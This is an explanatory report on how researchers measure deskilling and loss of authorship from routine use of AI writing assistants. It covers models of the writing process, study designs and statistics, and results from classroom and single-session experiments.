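# Measuring deskilling and loss of authorship from routine use of AI writing assistants

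## Writing, writing assistants and the difference between help and learning

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that generates and edits prose on request. A writing assistant is any LLM-based tool that suggests, drafts or revises text for a writer. It may be a chatbot such as ChatGPT or a feature in an email program or word processor. Many people now use these tools routinely, and researchers have begun to ask whether this makes them worse at writing alone, less critical of text they put their names to, and less recognizable in their own prose. Answering these questions requires some idea of what the tool did and what the writer did, which is rarely clear from the finished text.

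### What assistants do and who uses them

The assistants that intervene least are grammar checkers, which mark or fix spelling, agreement and punctuation in existing sentences. Autocomplete proposes the next few words as the writer types, and the writer accepts them with a keystroke or keeps typing. Rewriting tools return a new version of a passage, perhaps shorter or more polite. A chatbot can do all of this, and can also suggest ideas before there is any text, comment on a draft without changing it, or write the whole text from a one-line instruction.

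People who are free to use a chatbot as they like use it in different ways. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 55 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and let them use an LLM however they liked. Some asked it for arguments or had it expand on their own text. Others wrote a first paragraph and let the model finish, asked it to review what they had written, or had it write the entire essay. Twelve of the 55 refused to let it generate their essay at all.

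Estimates of how many people use AI to write depend heavily on the question asked. According to YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?*, 51% of Americans never use AI to write, down from 60% in August 2025, while the share who do so at least weekly has risen from 12% to 17%. Figures for AI use of any kind are much higher. Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026) found that 65% of US adults surveyed in May 2026 had used an LLM in the past week. Near-daily use is growing fastest. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* put the share of adults using AI at least six days a week at 19% in August 2026, up from 8% in March. Most people who use an LLM in a given week therefore do not report writing with one. Many are presumably looking things up, and some may not count having a paragraph tidied as writing with AI.

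People who write with AI mostly use it for parts of the job. YouGov's August 2025 poll found that 50% of them used it to generate ideas, 48% to revise particular sentences or phrases, and 35% to write parts of documents or messages. Among US adults overall, 34% said they had used AI to write an email at some point, according to AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025).

Usage logs show how people use AI assistants without relying on what they remember or admit to. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers over about 1.1 million sampled conversations and found that writing made up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025, or nearly 290 million messages a day on their count of work messages. This broad category includes summarizing and translating. In about two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT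 to modify text they had supplied, so requests to write something from scratch made up a minority of the messages.

More recent company data give no equally clear percentage. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than one billion ChatGPT users and lists writing among the three leading uses, alongside practical guidance and information-seeking. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that creating written and visual materials still led work use in the first quarter of 2026, though its share was shrinking. All of these logs cover accounts that individuals manage and exclude those that employers provide, so they miss a lot of office writing.

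### Planning, putting into words, reviewing

The standard account of what a writer does comes from Linda Flower and John Hayes, who asked people to think aloud while composing and studied the transcripts. Their 1981 paper, *A Cognitive Process Theory of Writing*, divides writing into three processes. Planning covers finding ideas, organizing them and setting goals. Translating, which this report calls putting into words, turns the plan into sentences. Reviewing covers evaluating the text and revising it. Writers move back and forth between these processes rather than completing them in order. For example, a writer halfway through a sentence may see that the argument is wrong and return to planning. Flower and Hayes used the term "monitor" for whatever determines when a writer switches.

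Hayes later took much of this apart. In Hayes, in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, the model gains motivation and transcription (the business of physically getting words down) and loses the monitor, along with planning and reviewing as separate processes. The older three-part version is still the handier one for sorting out what a tool has done, and a short email is enough to show it:

> Hi Dana, the supplier's figures came two days late, so the budget report won't be ready on Friday. Could I send it on Tuesday? You can have the first half on Friday if that helps. Sam

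Most of what Dana will react to comes from planning. Sam decided to ask for more time instead of working through the weekend, chose Tuesday over Monday, gave the supplier as the reason, and thought of offering half the report on time. Sam then expressed this in three dozen words. On rereading, Sam fixed a typo and noticed that the first version had not proposed a new date, so Sam had to do a little more planning.

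A grammar checker would have taken over only a small part of the reviewing, because it catches "wont" but not the missing date. If Sam asks a chatbot what is wrong with the draft, the chatbot evaluates it and Sam still revises it. If Sam asks for a more polite version, Sam has already judged the tone, and the tool supplies new wording, possibly with an apology that Sam never meant to make.

Autocomplete can change the content of a message as well as its wording. Suppose Sam types "Could I" and the suggestion reads "send it on Monday?" If Sam accepts, the requested deadline moves by a day. Asking a chatbot how to get more time without annoying a manager openly hands over the planning, and the offer of half the report might well come from the chatbot.

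An assistant can also write a full draft. Sam types "ask Dana to move the budget report to Tuesday" and gets back a complete email. Sam supplied the goal and the date. The tool did the rest of the planning and all of the wording, and it made up a reason for the delay because Sam gave none. Sam only has to review the email, but this is an unusual kind of review because Sam has no memory of making the choices in it. A suggested reply goes a step further, since Dana's mail program may offer "Tuesday works, thanks!" before Dana has considered the request.

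AI assistants also cross these boundaries when users try to keep them. Abdulhai and colleagues had three commercial LLMs revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, under various instructions. Even when asked only to correct grammar, the models changed the meaning significantly. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". The grammar edit removed "perhaps" and said that America is not ready until it can introduce them efficiently.

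The work can also be divided by depth. Chen (2026), in *Layer-sensitive cognitive offloading in generative AI-assisted writing*, distinguishes four layers of cognitive offloading, which is handing part of a mental task to something outside the head. The surface layer is grammar and vocabulary, the structural layer is outline and order, the ideas layer is claims and examples, and the reasoning layer is connecting evidence to claims and dealing with objections. In Sam's email, the offer of half the report is an idea, and inferring from figures two days late that the deadline should move by two working days is reasoning. Chen argues that a single request for reasoning may matter more to a learner than several requests about wording. If so, how often someone opens the assistant is a poor guide to how much of the writing they have given up.

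### Effects with a tool and effects of it

Most of the research relies on a distinction that is older than LLMs. In *Partners in Cognition*, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) separated effects *with* a technology from effects *of* it. Effects with a technology occur while a person and a machine work together. Effects of it remain when the person later works without the machine, and Salomon and colleagues called them the cognitive residue. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* illustrates the difference with a metronome. Playing the piano more rhythmically while it ticks is an effect with the metronome, and having better rhythm afterwards is an effect of it.

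In writing, assisted performance is the quality of what a person produces with the assistant, and unaided performance is the quality of what the same person produces without it. Assisted performance is a poor measure of unaided performance because it reflects the assistant's contribution as well as the person's. If Sam and a colleague who can barely write a sentence both send the same one-line instruction to the same chatbot, they get emails of about the same quality, and Dana can't tell from those emails which of them can write. Similarly, when someone's assisted text improves, their skill may have grown or stayed the same, or they may have undergone deskilling, in which routine use of the tool leaves unaided performance lower than it would otherwise have been.

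Chen followed 168 Chinese undergraduates through eight weeks of English academic writing. Some classes could use ChatGPT freely, while others could use it only within limits and had to explain what they did with each suggestion. While the tool was available, the free-use classes wrote better essays, averaging 4.02 on a five-point scale. In a supervised final essay without AI, the restricted classes scored 0.27 points higher. The margins are small, but ranking the two groups by their assisted work would have given the wrong order for how well they wrote without AI.

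AI can also help students learn even when it barely improves the work they do with it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had US undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, some with AI and some without. Access to AI hardly changed the quality of that essay. A week later, everyone wrote another essay on the same topic without AI, and the students who had previously used it did better on style and relevance to the question. This may be partly because they knew the material better, and the study tested a single session rather than routine use. Still, a researcher who had collected only the first essays would have concluded that AI made little difference.

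Salomon and colleagues thought that both sorts of effect depend on how mindfully the person engages with the machine, so the same tool could leave different residues in different users. *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology*, Salomon's earlier statement of the idea, sets a demanding standard by requiring that the residue be durable and generalize. An unaided test on the last day of a course, in the same genre as the practice, meets that standard only in part, which is why Chen calls the final essay a test of near transfer.

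Salomon and colleagues asked whether ability belongs to the individual or to the joint system of person and machine. If the tool is always available, the joint system may be all that matters to Sam's employer on most days, just as nobody tests accountants on long division. But individual ability still matters in an exam room, and when somebody has to notice that the draft contains an invented reason for the delay.

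Users can't settle the matter by introspection either. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 39% of LLM users said they were becoming overly dependent on LLMs for answers instead of thinking for themselves. This is a report of a feeling, and a person may feel dependent and still write as well as ever, or feel independent and write worse.

### Reading the numbers

Four statistical terms come up constantly in this research, and the two studies above supply examples of all of them.

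In a **randomized experiment**, researchers decide at random who gets the tool. Contractor and Reyes randomly assigned 211 students to computers in two rooms, only one of which allowed AI. If the students had chosen their own rooms, keen or struggling students might have been more likely to pick the AI room, which could have explained any later difference. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, but this applies only to the comparison between the rooms. Contractor and Reyes also report that students who had AI draft for them lost their gains in essay quality once they no longer had it, while those who used it to explain things tended to do better. The students chose how to use AI, so this second comparison is only suggestive.

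The **control group** does not get the tool being tested, and its results are used to estimate what would have happened to the other group without it. Control groups differ in what they go without, so this needs checking in each study. Here the control students still had an introductory reading, Wikipedia and a library website, so the study measures what AI adds to ordinary sources. Only about 68% of the students who were allowed AI used it, so the result is the effect of having access to AI, and the effect of using it could be larger.

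An **effect size in standard deviations** puts results from different tests on a common scale. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the group's average. On a five-question knowledge test straight after the first session, students with AI access scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the control group, whose average was 56.3%. That difference is about a third of a question per student. Scores in the control group had a standard deviation of about 25 points, so the effect was 0.27 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a student from the middle of the control group to about the 61st percentile.

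A **confidence interval** is a range around an estimate that shows how far chance might have moved it. Researchers build a 95% interval by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. When the interval for a difference excludes zero, they usually take the difference to be real. In Chen's study, the free-use classes scored 0.21 points higher than the restricted classes on assisted essays, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.36. But Chen assigned six whole classes to conditions, two to each, so anything peculiar to one class, such as its timetable, gets mixed up with the effect of the tool. Having 168 students in those classes does little to solve this problem. A separate test designed for so few classes gave a probability of 0.064 of seeing a gap at least that large if there were no true difference. That is above the customary cut-off of 0.05, so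 Chen calls the estimate imprecise.

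## What deskilling means and which study designs can detect it

Deskilling means that a person writes worse unaided than they would have if they had never used an AI writing assistant. It is hard to detect because nobody can observe how well that person would have written without the tool. Researchers have to estimate this, usually from other people's performance or the same person's past performance.

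### Skill lost and skill never gained

Deskilling covers both skill decay and the failure to acquire a skill. A journalist who could once structure a long feature alone, but no longer can after years of asking a chatbot for outlines, has suffered skill decay. A student who has used a chatbot for every essay since starting university, and never learned to structure one, has failed to acquire the skill. Medical researchers often use narrower terms. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, for example, reserves "deskilling" for the erosion of a skill someone already has, and uses "never-skilling" for the failure to develop one and "mis-skilling" for learning something wrong from faulty AI output. A medical paper that finds no deskilling in experienced doctors may therefore leave open whether students are failing to develop skills.

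Psychologists were studying skill decay long before LLMs. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 189 results from 53 articles on people who had stopped using a trained skill. The average loss grew from almost nothing just after training to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year, and it was larger for cognitive tasks than for physical ones. A larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), draws on 457 reports but covers skills with a motor component, so it is a weaker guide to writing.

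People who use writing assistants still write, though, and have stopped doing only parts of the work. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* treats this as disuse too, citing a study of airline pilots who had trained to fly by hand and then spent most of their careers with heavy automation. Their instrument scanning and manual control were rusty but largely intact, but they did much worse at keeping track of where the aircraft was and what came next. If writing works the same way, someone who hands over the planning for years might still produce clean sentences but struggle to find a line of argument. Only a test of unaided planning could confirm this analogy.

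In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) describe deskilling as a gradual process along a spectrum, so a study has to estimate how much skill has been lost and over what period. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, calls the loss of an existing skill the most visible kind of harm, because earlier assessments showed competence. But this is true only if someone kept those assessments. Few offices have records of how well their staff could write unaided in 2022, and a student who never acquired the skill has no earlier, higher score for comparison.

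### Other reasons for a poor unaided score

People sometimes write badly without an assistant because they don't make the effort. A developer in a study by METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI systems, compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Someone who feels this way may stop after two paragraphs of a test essay, and their low score will be a poor measure of their ability. Researchers can pay participants for quality, record how long they spend and test them again. The problem was motivation if the score recovers as soon as the writer makes an effort, and lost skill if recovery takes weeks of practice. Low motivation can also lead to lost skill over time, since people who dislike writing unaided will practice it less.

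A loss of confidence is also different from a loss of skill. In the interviews for *Effects of Large Language Model–Based Offerings on the Well-Being of Students*, 15 participants said their essay writing had declined, and one said they no longer knew how to write emails. They may be right, but the interviews did not test their writing. Self-reports can also understate a decline. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) warns that professionals may not know how far their skills have decayed and often play it down when asked.

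The hardest case for the definition is a shift from one skill to another. A hypothetical press officer spends two years correcting AI drafts. Over that time, the officer's score on an unaided drafting test falls from 75 to 67. The officer's score on an editing test, which uses flawed text by a human writer and allows no assistant, rises from 60 to 70. The average of the two scores therefore rises by one point.

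The press officer has been deskilled in drafting, provided the tool caused the decline, but not in editing. The cause matters because an officer promoted to editor in 2015 would also have drafted less, with no AI involved. Whether the officer has been deskilled in writing as a whole depends on how much weight drafting gets, and there is no neutral way to set that weight. An employer who only needs an editor may reasonably be pleased. *Upskilling, reskilling and deskilling when using welfare technologies*, a study of Swedish care work, uses "reskilling" for a similar move into coordinating and troubleshooting. The label is useful as long as it doesn't hide the loss. A study therefore has to name the skill it tests, because one overall mark for writing quality could miss the changes in both drafting and editing.

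### Sixty points at the start

Suppose two groups of trainees take an unaided writing test and both average 60. For the next year, the AI group writes with an assistant and the control group writes without one. Both then take another unaided test of equal difficulty, and the control group averages 68. The table gives two possible results for the AI group.

| AI group's final score | Change from its own start | Gap to the control group | What happened |
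|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | up 2 | 6 points | lost growth |
| 55 | down 5 | 13 points | decay, plus lost growth |

If the AI group finishes with a score of 62, it has improved by two points but has still undergone deskilling, because the control group gained eight points from a year of ordinary practice. This kind of deskilling is failure to acquire. If the AI group finishes at 55, it has fallen five points below its starting score, which is decay. It is then 13 points behind the control group, because it lost five points and missed the eight-point gain.

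Without a baseline, a researcher who sees only the scores of 68 and 62 can't tell whether the AI group lost skill or merely gained less. If the trainees chose their own groups, the AI group may have been six points weaker from the start, in which case the assistant had no effect. Random assignment addresses this self-selection, but the researcher still doesn't know where the groups started. Even if the scores were 68 and 55, both groups could have started at 50 and improved.

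Without a control group, a study can't show whether the assistant caused a change in scores. A rise from 60 to 62 looks like modest learning, and a school might report it as a success even if students might have improved more without the assistant. A fall from 60 to 55 looks like harm from AI, but if the second test came in exam week, everyone's scores might have dropped to 55 with or without the assistant.

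A group average can hide decay in individual trainees. If an AI group averages 62, all its trainees may have scored close to 62, or half may have risen to 70 while the other half fell to 54. Only before-and-after scores for each trainee would reveal the decay in the second case.

### Surveys, follow-ups and crossovers

Most of the evidence on AI dependence comes from cross-sectional surveys, which question people once. In *Association between generative AI dependence and medical students' clinical reasoning*, for example, students who scored one standard deviation higher on AI dependence scored about 0.38 standard deviations lower on critical thinking, after adjustment for grades, year of study and other factors. How often they used AI made almost no difference once dependence was accounted for. The result is equally compatible with AI weakening critical thinking and with weaker critical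 thinkers coming to depend on AI, which is the order that *Differentiation under pressure* proposes. *Dependence on Generative Artificial Intelligence Among Medical Students*, another survey, found only weak-to-small associations and acknowledges that its design can't establish cause.

Repeating a survey doesn't necessarily show whether individuals change. *Evolution of University Students' AI Dependency and Creativity* has four waves, but they are repeated cross-sections, so they can show change in a student population but not in any particular student.

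A before-and-after test supplies the missing baseline. In the best-known example, from medicine, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centers introduced an AI detection tool. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of 795 unassisted procedures before the change and in 22.4% of 648 afterward. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But, as with the trainees, there was no control group, and the review lists a general trend over time, a different mix of patients and the season as other possible causes. An interrupted time series would add measurements from many earlier months to show whether detection was already falling.

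A planned study can run into the same problem. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a trial in Norway, the inexperienced doctors saw older patients with more symptoms in the third phase than in the first, and some did few procedures in the third. Similarly, in a writing study, if the later essay question is harder, scores fall whether or not the writers have been using AI, so a careful researcher gives half the group question A first and the other half question B first.

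A delayed follow-up helps distinguish a lasting loss of skill from a temporary dip. The researcher tests people without the assistant before the period of AI use, just after it, and again weeks or months later. A drop that has disappeared by the last test probably came from low motivation or from having to readjust to writing alone. What people do before the last test also affects its result. If they write without AI for a month, a recovery may be relearning, and if they go straight back to ChatGPT, the last test includes the effects of another month of use. With random assignment and a control group, this is the strongest of the common designs, and the best trials of unaided writing come close to it.

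Employers can't easily keep half their staff away from AI for a year. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a theoretical paper on worker skill, suggests measuring skill with "holdout" tasks that employees do without AI, repeated over time, or with the tasks they take over when the AI fails. Holdout tasks seem more trustworthy, at least if the employer picks them at random. The tasks on which AI fails are likely to be unusual, and they may become more so as the tools improve, which would make a worker whose skill hasn't changed appear to decline.

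In a crossover, every participant works both with and without the assistant, and the order varies. Each person serves as their own comparison, so researchers need fewer people and don't have to worry that one group was more talented. This design works well for studying assisted performance but poorly for deskilling, because it assumes that the first period doesn't affect the second, and deskilling is such an effect. Researchers can look for it by comparing people who had the assistant first with people who had it second, but that again means comparing different groups, which are often small. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) points out that only 18 of the 54 participants in the MIT brain-recording study completed the session in which they switched conditions.

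### Who takes the test, and how often

Deskilling studies need people to work without AI, and the people who depend on it most may refuse. METR had this problem in a study of speed rather than skill. Starting in August 2025, it paid 57 experienced software developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged participation. It concluded that its estimates of how much AI speeds developers up were unreliable and probably too low.

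A writing study would lose the same kind of person. The AI group's final average of 55 could come from a fifth of its members scoring 35 and the rest scoring 60. If the lowest fifth dropped out before the final test, the average would be 60, which would hide the decay. Researchers would then conclude that a year with an assistant did no harm beyond some lost growth. Dropout can also exaggerate harm if the best writers get bored and leave. Researchers can check whether leavers differed from stayers at the start, but they can't learn from this what happened to the leavers afterward.

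Participants who join partway through a study also make changes over time hard to interpret. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German institute in three waves over about six months. The waves had 21, 36 and 23 participants, so at least 15 people in the second wave had not been in the first. Daily AI use rose from 11 of 21 participants (52.4%) to 22 of 23 (95.7%). With so few people, some of them new, and no control group, differences between waves may reflect who answered. Hümmer and colleagues call the study a pilot and say that it can't support causal claims. Their results also give a reason to be cautious about self-assessment, because on the hardest of four mathematical problems, participants' confidence in their answers exceeded their actual accuracy by about 35 percentage points.

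People tend to score higher the second time they take a test, because they know the format and have thought about the timing. Jolakoski and colleagues note that longitudinal models don't automatically separate these practice effects from real change. If practice affects both groups equally, a control group corrects the comparison between them, but not the measured change within each group. Suppose practice adds five points to everyone's second score. Without it, the trainees who ended on 68 and 62 would have scored 63 and 57. The gap is still six points, so the estimate of deskilling doesn't change. But the AI group is now below its starting level of 60, so part of what looked like lost growth was a decline in existing skill.

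### Following the same people without assigning the tool

In a panel study, researchers measure the same people several times and let them use AI as they please. The study can run for years and captures natural use, but without random assignment, researchers have to infer the direction of cause from timing. They usually did this with a cross-lagged panel model, which tests whether people with high AI reliance at one wave have lower confidence at the next than others who started with the same confidence. The model also tests the reverse, whether people with low confidence at one wave rely on AI more at the next than others who started with the same reliance.

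Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, showed that this can produce spurious results when people differ in stable ways. Some students are always anxious about writing and always lean on AI. Comparing them with confident students who rarely use it reveals a difference between two kinds of student, and the older model can mistake that for a process in which one thing changes the other. Their alternative, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, first splits every score into three parts:

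> score = average for that wave + the person's stable level + the person's deviation at that wave

Take an invented student, Lin, who answers questions about reliance and confidence on scales from 1 to 5. In April the average student scores 3.0 on reliance. Lin generally scores half a point above average, so the expected score is 3.5. Lin's actual score is 3.9, a deviation of +0.4. For confidence the April average is 3.2 and Lin is generally 0.3 below it, which gives an expected 2.9. Lin scores 2.4, a deviation of −0.5. Lin is relying on AI more than usual for Lin, and feeling less confident than usual for Lin. (In practice the model estimates the spread of stable levels from everyone's repeated answers, and nobody reads Lin's off directly.)

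The model then uses the deviations at one wave to predict the deviations at the next:

> confidence deviation now = a × last confidence deviation + b × last reliance deviation + remainder
>
> reliance deviation now = c × last reliance deviation + d × last confidence deviation + remainder

The coefficients *a* and *c* measure how much a temporary rise or fall in confidence or AI reliance carries over to the next measurement. The cross-lagged paths are *b*, which should be negative if relying on AI more than usual lowers students' confidence, and *d*, which should be negative if a dip in confidence leads them to rely on AI more.

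Removing stable differences does not establish that the paths are causal. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, stresses that another variable may change over time and affect both measures. For example, a discouraging mark in March could lower Lin's confidence at once and increase Lin's use of AI a few weeks later.

Researchers also disagree about whether to remove stable differences at all. Hamaker (2023) reports in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward* that defenders of the older model say many psychological theories are about longer-lasting differences. *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* rejects such defenses, yet the older model remains in use, for instance in *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*, a three-wave study of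 372 people. The defenders' point has some force for deskilling. If two years of heavy AI use had already damaged Lin's confidence before the first wave, the newer model would count the damage as part of Lin's stable level. If everyone's confidence fell together during the study, the wave averages would absorb the decline. The newer model's cross-lagged paths detect only erosion that appears in individuals' fluctuations during the study.

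### Du and Yu's four waves

Du and Yu (2026), in *Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?*, applied the newer model to undergraduates in Chinese Language and Literature at three universities in eastern China. The students answered questionnaires in February, April, September and November 2025. Six items measured their reliance on AI for literary writing assignments, and seven measured their confidence in writing poems, prose and short fiction themselves. Du and Yu analyzed data from 387 students, of whom 298 completed all four waves. Students who dropped out did not differ noticeably from the others at the start, and early changes in reliance or confidence did not predict who would drop out.

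When a student's confidence fell below its usual level, reliance tended to be higher at the next wave. A dip of one standard deviation in confidence went with a rise of about 0.28 standard deviations in reliance (standardized path −0.276, p < .001). In raw points, Lin's half-point dip would predict about 0.12 points of extra reliance. If people turn to AI because they already lack confidence, heavy users will look worse than light users in the surveys even where the tool has done them no harm.

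The path from reliance to later confidence was −0.085, with a p-value of .072, just above the usual cut-off of .05. Du and Yu are careful not to report this as evidence that reliance does not erode confidence. Their standard error of 0.048 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.18 to +0.01, which includes zero but also effects twice as large as the estimate. Among the 298 students with complete data, the path was −0.100 and did pass the cut-off (p = .037), but the two estimates are so similar that it matters little that only one passed.

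Du and Yu also ran simulations to estimate their study's statistical power, the chance of getting a significant result if an effect of a given size is real. For a true path of −0.085, power was 53%, so a study like theirs would miss such an effect almost half the time. Schmidt (2025), in *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis*, objects to such calculations because power computed from the observed effect adds nothing to the p-value. The objection is sound, and the confidence interval shows the same uncertainty without a simulation. Power is more useful for planning. Du and Yu estimate that a study would need about 700 students for an 80% chance of detecting a path of that size, and about four times as many if the true effect were half as big.

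The two paths differed significantly (p = .003), so over these intervals dips in confidence predicted reliance more strongly than the reverse. That may not hold over longer periods. Du and Yu suggest that one discouraging episode could send a student to AI, whereas erosion might take a long period of missed practice. Average confidence stayed between 3.21 and 3.23 in all four waves, which counts against a rapid decline across the whole group. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't rule out that confidence would have grown without AI.

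Both scores come from questionnaires, and the study did not test how well the students wrote, so it did not measure skill. A student may lose confidence after reading better writers and still write better stories. To study deskilling, the researchers would have to add an unaided story at each wave, marked by readers who don't know how much AI the student uses. They would also have to deal with students getting used to the test and the heaviest AI users missing it.

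## How people write after the assistant is taken away

Du and Yu asked students how confident they felt, which doesn't show how well they could write. Other researchers have tested writing ability directly by giving people an assistant, taking it away and having them work alone. Some did worse than people who never had the assistant, some did about equally well, and some did better. They had used AI for a few minutes to several weeks.

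### Weeks of classroom writing

Chen's eight-week comparison of free and restricted ChatGPT use also included two classes that wrote without AI, which make it possible to look for deskilling.

All six classes wrote a supervised essay at the start, then three course assignments, then another supervised essay in week 8. The students with AI used GPT-5.3 through ChatGPT, and only for the assignments. Those in the free-use classes could ask it for help with any part of the essay. Those in the restricted classes could ask for outline options, comments on weak points or help with wording, but not for whole paragraphs, a final thesis statement or a full counterargument. They also had to record whether they accepted, changed or rejected each suggestion, and why. Two raters scored each essay's quality from 1 to 5 without knowing which group it came from.

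| Classes | First essay, no AI | Third assignment | Week 8 essay, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.22 | 3.69 | 3.66 |
| Restricted AI | 3.25 | 3.96 | 3.88 |
| Free AI use | 3.20 | 4.15 | 3.59 |

The free-use classes' average fell by 0.56 points when they lost the assistant, but ChatGPT had supplied part of the work in the third assignment. These classes started 0.02 points behind the no-AI classes and finished 0.07 points behind in week 8, a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations. The raters also gave a separate score for higher-order thinking, which covers depth of argument, use of evidence, judgment and revision. The free-use classes averaged 3.43 on this score and the no-AI classes 3.60, a wider gap of about 0.45 standard deviations.

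On average, the free-use classes scored 0.39 points higher in week 8 than at the start, so there is no sign of skill decay. The no-AI classes gained 0.44 points. If that difference is real, the free-use classes learned slightly less. It may also be due to chance, which Chen's class-level tests for week 8 can't rule out because they compare only the two AI conditions.

Before statistical adjustment, the restricted classes finished 0.29 points ahead of the free-use classes. Only about a quarter of that gap came from the free-use classes finishing behind the no-AI classes. The rest came from the restricted classes finishing ahead of the no-AI classes, so the full gap overstates any harm from free use.

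This larger gap is still uncertain, like the gap on the assisted essays, because it comes from comparing only two classes with two others. If the four AI classes differed only by luck, the two restricted classes would take the top two places in one out of six such studies. Chen's test, which also accounts for the size of the differences, gives probabilities between 0.050 and 0.063 for the four unaided measures. Better teaching is an unlikely explanation because two instructors each taught one class in every condition, but a keener group of students remains a possible one.

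Ordinary chatbot use did no measurable harm in a similar study in Jordan. *Climate-control ChatGPT for EFL writing and AI literacy* (Aldamen, Alawneh and colleagues, 2026) followed 120 students of English as a foreign language, also in six classes. Two classes had no ChatGPT. Two used it as a general helper but could not ask it for a complete essay or have it replace full paragraphs. The last two used a version instructed to act as a tutor, which asked one question at a time, made students state a claim before it offered suggestions, and left the final wording to them. After three rounds of writing, the students wrote one essay without AI straight away and another four weeks later.

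By the later essay, the no-AI classes had improved on their pretest by 0.88 points on a 20-point scale, the ordinary ChatGPT classes by 1.75 and the tutored classes by 3.18. After adjustment for starting scores and other differences, the ordinary ChatGPT classes were 0.72 points ahead of the no-AI classes (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 1.32).

This study had a baseline, a no-AI group and a delayed test, so it could have detected a loss of skill or a failure to learn that lasted about a month. On average, it found neither. But the ordinary ChatGPT classes started with the lowest scores (9.80, against 10.60 without AI) and ended about level with the no-AI classes, at 11.55 and 11.48. Low scorers tend to improve on a second test whatever they do in between, and adjustment may not fully remove this effect. Unlike Chen's, the study's confidence intervals don't account for the small number of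 classes. The tutored classes also had an advantage because their tutoring included repeated questions about AI, harm and consciousness, which were the essay topics.

A nine-week Chinese study of second-language (L2) writing has a delayed test but no group without AI. *Personalized GenAI coaching and self-regulation in L2 writing* (Yuan, 2026) randomly assigned students to two versions of a system built on the LLM Doubao. One version commented on something in the student's draft, explained why a particular strategy would help, and asked an open question. The other gave ready-made prompts. The 92 students who finished wrote four essays with AI in weeks 2 to 5 and essays without it in weeks 1, 6 and 9.

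Average unaided scores, out of 100, went from 70.5 to 74.5 and then 73.9 with personalized coaching, and from 69.6 to 71.3 and then 71.5 with ready-made prompts. The difference between the two groups' changes could easily be chance (p = .101). But students in the coaching group reported a larger fall in their dependence on AI, so a questionnaire alone would have made the coaching look more successful than the essay scores do.

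Neither group fell below its starting level, which is evidence against an average decline in skill over the nine weeks. Yuan's study had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether using AI kept participants from gaining skills they would otherwise have gained. Participants also wrote everything unsupervised in their own time, and some may have used another chatbot for the essays they were supposed to write alone.

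### After a single session

A much shorter experiment provides the clearest evidence that using AI can make the next piece of unaided writing worse. In *Borrowed or kept?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 900 students and early-career workers to write an argumentative essay in one of three ways. One group had Alibaba's LLM Qwen3.5 generate the arguments and was told to adopt its text with minimal changes. Another had to submit a position and an outline before the AI panel opened, then note at least one disagreement with the AI and write the final text in their own words. The third group had no AI. Fifteen to twenty minutes later, everyone wrote a second essay without AI, on a different public-policy question.

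Two raters scored the reasoning in each essay from 1 to 7. On the second essay, people who had adopted the AI's text scored 0.38 points lower than those who had never had AI (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.59), a fairly small effect of 0.28 standard deviations. Their essays also contained a narrower range of ideas but were no less original. People who had worked out a position first scored 0.21 points higher than the no-AI group, but this difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

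The main analysis covers only 659 of the 900 people. The people left out include 69 members of the no-AI group whose essays looked AI-written, a judgment that is hard to check. Putting them back left the estimate at 0.38, and filling in the missing scores statistically for all 900 gave 0.39, so the exclusions did not create the result.

The experiment therefore shows that a single use of AI lowered unaided performance, but it did not test routine use. Liu, Guo and colleagues describe the result as an immediate drop and say they have not demonstrated lasting deskilling. They also designed the copying condition as an extreme case, and few people are required to accept whatever a chatbot gives them.

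A similar drop appears in mathematics and reading. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants worked through a series of problems with or without a GPT-5 sidebar that could give them the answer on request. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on correct answers.

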